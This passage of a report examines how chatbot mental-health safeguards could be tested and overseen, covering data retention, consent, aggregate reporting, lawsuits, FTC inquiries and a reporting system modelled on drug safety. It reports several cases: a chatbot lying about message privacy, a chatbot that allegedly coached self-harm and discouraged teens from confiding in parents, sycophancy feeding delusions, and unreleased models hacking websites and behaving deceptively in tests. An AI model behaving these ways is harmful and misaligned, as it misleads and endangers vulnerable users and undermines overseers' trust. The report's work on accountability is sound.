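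The drawback is that nobody would learn how often the classifier was wrong. Phones could send back anonymous totals, such as how many users saw the button and how many pressed it, but those totals would not include the people the classifier missed.

#### Short retention

An operator can't sell, leak or hand over conversations it has deleted. But a system that deletes everything after a month can't detect a danger that builds over three months. The Raines could not have described their son's last months in such detail without his logs. California's new law will require operators to keep records of conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years.

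A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary chats early and keep only brief notes, like OpenAI's safety summaries, for longer. The operator would also need to limit who can read the notes and promise not to sell them. Otherwise a future buyer would get a file mainly about the most vulnerable users.

#### Consent

Users could decide separately whether to allow human review, alerts to a contact and use of their chats in research. They should make these choices when they are well, not during a crisis. The choices mean little if a chatbot then gives users false information about who can read their messages, as the Character.AI "therapist" did. Operators therefore need to test how their chatbots answer questions about privacy.

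Consent also limits what researchers can conclude, because people who agree to share their chats may be less secretive, or less ill, than those who refuse. And a user can't consent on behalf of a sister or colleague whose secrets appear in the conversation.

#### Aggregate reporting

An operator can publish totals without publishing any conversation. It should report how many alerts it had, what share of them reviewers confirmed, and how many people at risk it missed. The last figure is the hardest to get. In the earlier example of a million users, the classifier missed 150 of the 1,500 people at risk, who were among almost 989,000 unflagged users. Reviewers choosing unflagged users at random would have to read the chats of about 6,600 to find one person the classifier had missed.

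That is a lot of intrusion for each error found. Reviewers can reduce it by focusing on conversations that scored just below the threshold, or by writing test conversations whose correct answer they already know. Neither method gives a full estimate of the missed cases, because some messages from people in danger will score close to zero, as Adam Raine's parents say the last image he uploaded did.

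### Who could discover that a safeguard fails?

Developers hold nearly all the evidence and mostly evaluate their own safeguards. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. Some of the available checks could expose a safeguard that doesn't work, but others probably wouldn't.

| Check | Could it reveal a failure? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
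| Figures an operator publishes | Only if it chooses to publish bad results | The operator picks the test |
| Annual counts of crisis referrals | Hardly ever | Omit missed cases and what happened afterwards |
| Independent audits | Yes, if auditors test the product and see the data | The public may get only a summary |
| Outsiders' test accounts | Yes, in the situations they test | Can't show why the safeguard failed |
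| Lawsuits | Yes, through internal documents | Slow, and a settlement can end the search |
| Regulators' investigations | Yes | Findings may stay confidential |
| Incident reports | Yes, if someone notices the harm | Can't show how common it is |

Brinsa describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's parental alerts in October 2026. The group set up four ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and linked each to a parent's account. The parent accounts in the UK and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Those in the United States and Canada received nothing, although the testers kept checking for at least five days.

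This result fits poorly with the Youth AI Safety Institute's conclusion that alerts come only after weeks of sensitive conversations. Four accounts are too few to explain the difference. Unlike the testers, OpenAI could look up whether its reviewers saw the American and Canadian conversations and dismissed them, or whether the software never flagged them. OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the findings and objected that testers don't apply the method consistently across AI products.

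Outside researchers lack data more than money. OpenAI helped fund DelusionEval, which reported unflattering results about OpenAI's models. But DelusionEval used conversations from 18 users, while OpenAI holds those of more than a billion. Developers could best make their claims believable by stating in advance what result would count as failure, publishing the number of cases behind each percentage, and letting outside researchers run randomised tests of features such as break prompts.

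### What regulators have done so far

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand protection against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, and for direct notice to users who had received such outputs. Either measure would test whether a safeguard works, but the letter can't compel companies to adopt them.

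States took stronger steps in 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* describes a multistate inquiry into whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, how well its safeguards work, and how OpenAI uses people's data. Florida became the first state to sue the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

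#### The eight states' lawsuits

In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in a separate case under its own consumer protection law. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the complaints. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had shared with it. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

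OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The incidents in the complaints may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the current version is not clearly safer. The cases are less than two months old, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

Lawsuits may be most useful as a check because of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The lawsuits against TikTok and Meta revealed internal figures on how few minors used their break reminders, which no outsider could have known. Discovery in the OpenAI cases could show whether the company has measured its break prompts or crisis referrals, and what it found. But the public may never see the documents if the parties settle. Meta ended a trial by settling in August 2026, agreeing to pay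 $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has opened two inquiries. One is a study of companion chatbots, for which the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The answers could reveal a great deal about failing safeguards, but more than a year later the agency does not appear to have published any findings.

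The other is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that began in summer 2026 and could lead to legal action. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The agency has announced no outcome.

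This investigation arose mainly from incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may reveal little about how chatbots respond to people in distress. It could still matter to such people because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, which may include advertising a safeguard that the company knows rarely works.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia require transparency now instead of waiting for conclusive science, because voluntary commitments largely failed with social media and a shortage of public data delayed action. This is a sensible argument for requiring companies to record and report, which would produce the missing evidence, but a weaker one for requiring a particular safeguard, such as a three-hour reminder, before anyone has tested it.

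### A reporting system modelled on medicines

Researchers need conversations from many products, including cases in which harm was possible but uncertain. For example, a user may have become preoccupied with a chatbot for a month and then recovered, or two clinicians may disagree about whether she was delusional. Such cases would help provide the comparison that the study of 19 users lacked.

Drug safety reporting is a useful precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers. Patients and doctors report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious side effect not listed on the drug's label must report it within 15 days. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the effect. The agency looks for patterns across many reports and investigates suspicious patterns by other means.

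A similar system for chatbots could work like this:

1. A user, relative or clinician files a short report on what happened, which chatbot was involved and when. Operators must report serious cases they learn of within a fixed time.
2. The operator adds the model version and lists the safeguards the user encountered, such as reminders, referrals or alerts.
3. If the user consents, the transcript goes to an independent body. Researchers send their analysis to that body's computers and receive only the totals, so they never take a copy of the chats away. England's OpenSAFELY system already handles medical records in this way.
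4. Operators invite a random sample of equally heavy users to donate ordinary conversations for comparison.
5. The body publishes the patterns it finds, and the operator has to respond to them.

With the second step, the system would test whether safeguards work. For example, if many reports described people who received a crisis referral but continued the same conversation until they came to harm, that would suggest a weakness in referrals.

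#### How to find a pattern without knowing the number of users

Drug regulators often calculate a proportional reporting ratio. For chatbots, it would be:

ratio = (share of reports about one chatbot that mention a harm) / (share of reports about all other chatbots that mention it)

Suppose the body has 400 reports about one chatbot and 1,600 about all the others, and 80 reports in each group mention delusions. That is 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, a ratio of 4. Drug regulators commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more as a reason to look closer, if there are enough cases and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

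A ratio of 4 would not mean that the chatbot is four times as likely to cause delusions. A newspaper story about one user's delusion could raise the ratio by prompting similar reports about the same product. The ratio would also rise if the chatbot attracted fewer complaints of other kinds. Most drug side effects go unreported, and delusions may be reported even less, since people often don't recognise their own.

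Such a reporting system would be both harder to run and more useful for chatbots than for drugs. Every pill in a batch is the same, while a chatbot replies differently to each user and may change overnight. Reports would therefore need exact dates and versions, so that a cluster just after an update would stand out. Chatbots also have no prescriber to notice that something is wrong. Psychologists could partly fill that role, since 35% of those in a survey cited by JCOTS said that patients were using chatbots as an additional mental health professional.

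### What can fairly be asked of users and families?

Much of the public evidence on delusional spirals comes from people who went through one and handed over their conversations. Moore and colleagues found participants with help from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and from Allan Brooks, whose chatbot had encouraged his supposed mathematical discovery. Support groups can notice a new kind of harm early because they hear from families before a lawsuit or study begins.

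Volunteers can reasonably be asked to record cases consistently, with dates, product names and whether the account comes from the user or a relative, but they shouldn't have to be the main warning system for companies that earn billions. Operators or governments should pay for the reporting system and for people who can answer distressed callers.

It is reasonable to ask users to choose a trusted contact while they are well, and to save a copy of any conversation that worries them before deleting their account. But nobody should expect a person in the middle of a delusion to judge whether the chatbot is flattering them, or a 14-year-old to understand a privacy policy that Justice Department lawyers found ambiguous.

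Relatives are better placed to notice lost sleep, secrecy or a sudden sense of mission. They can ask which chatbot the person uses and what it has been saying, then tell a doctor. Asking is better than reading a teenager's every message, which may lead the teenager to switch to an account the parents don't know about. Parents also can't compare their child's experience with a million others, so the operator and its auditors must remain responsible for finding out whether the alerts work.
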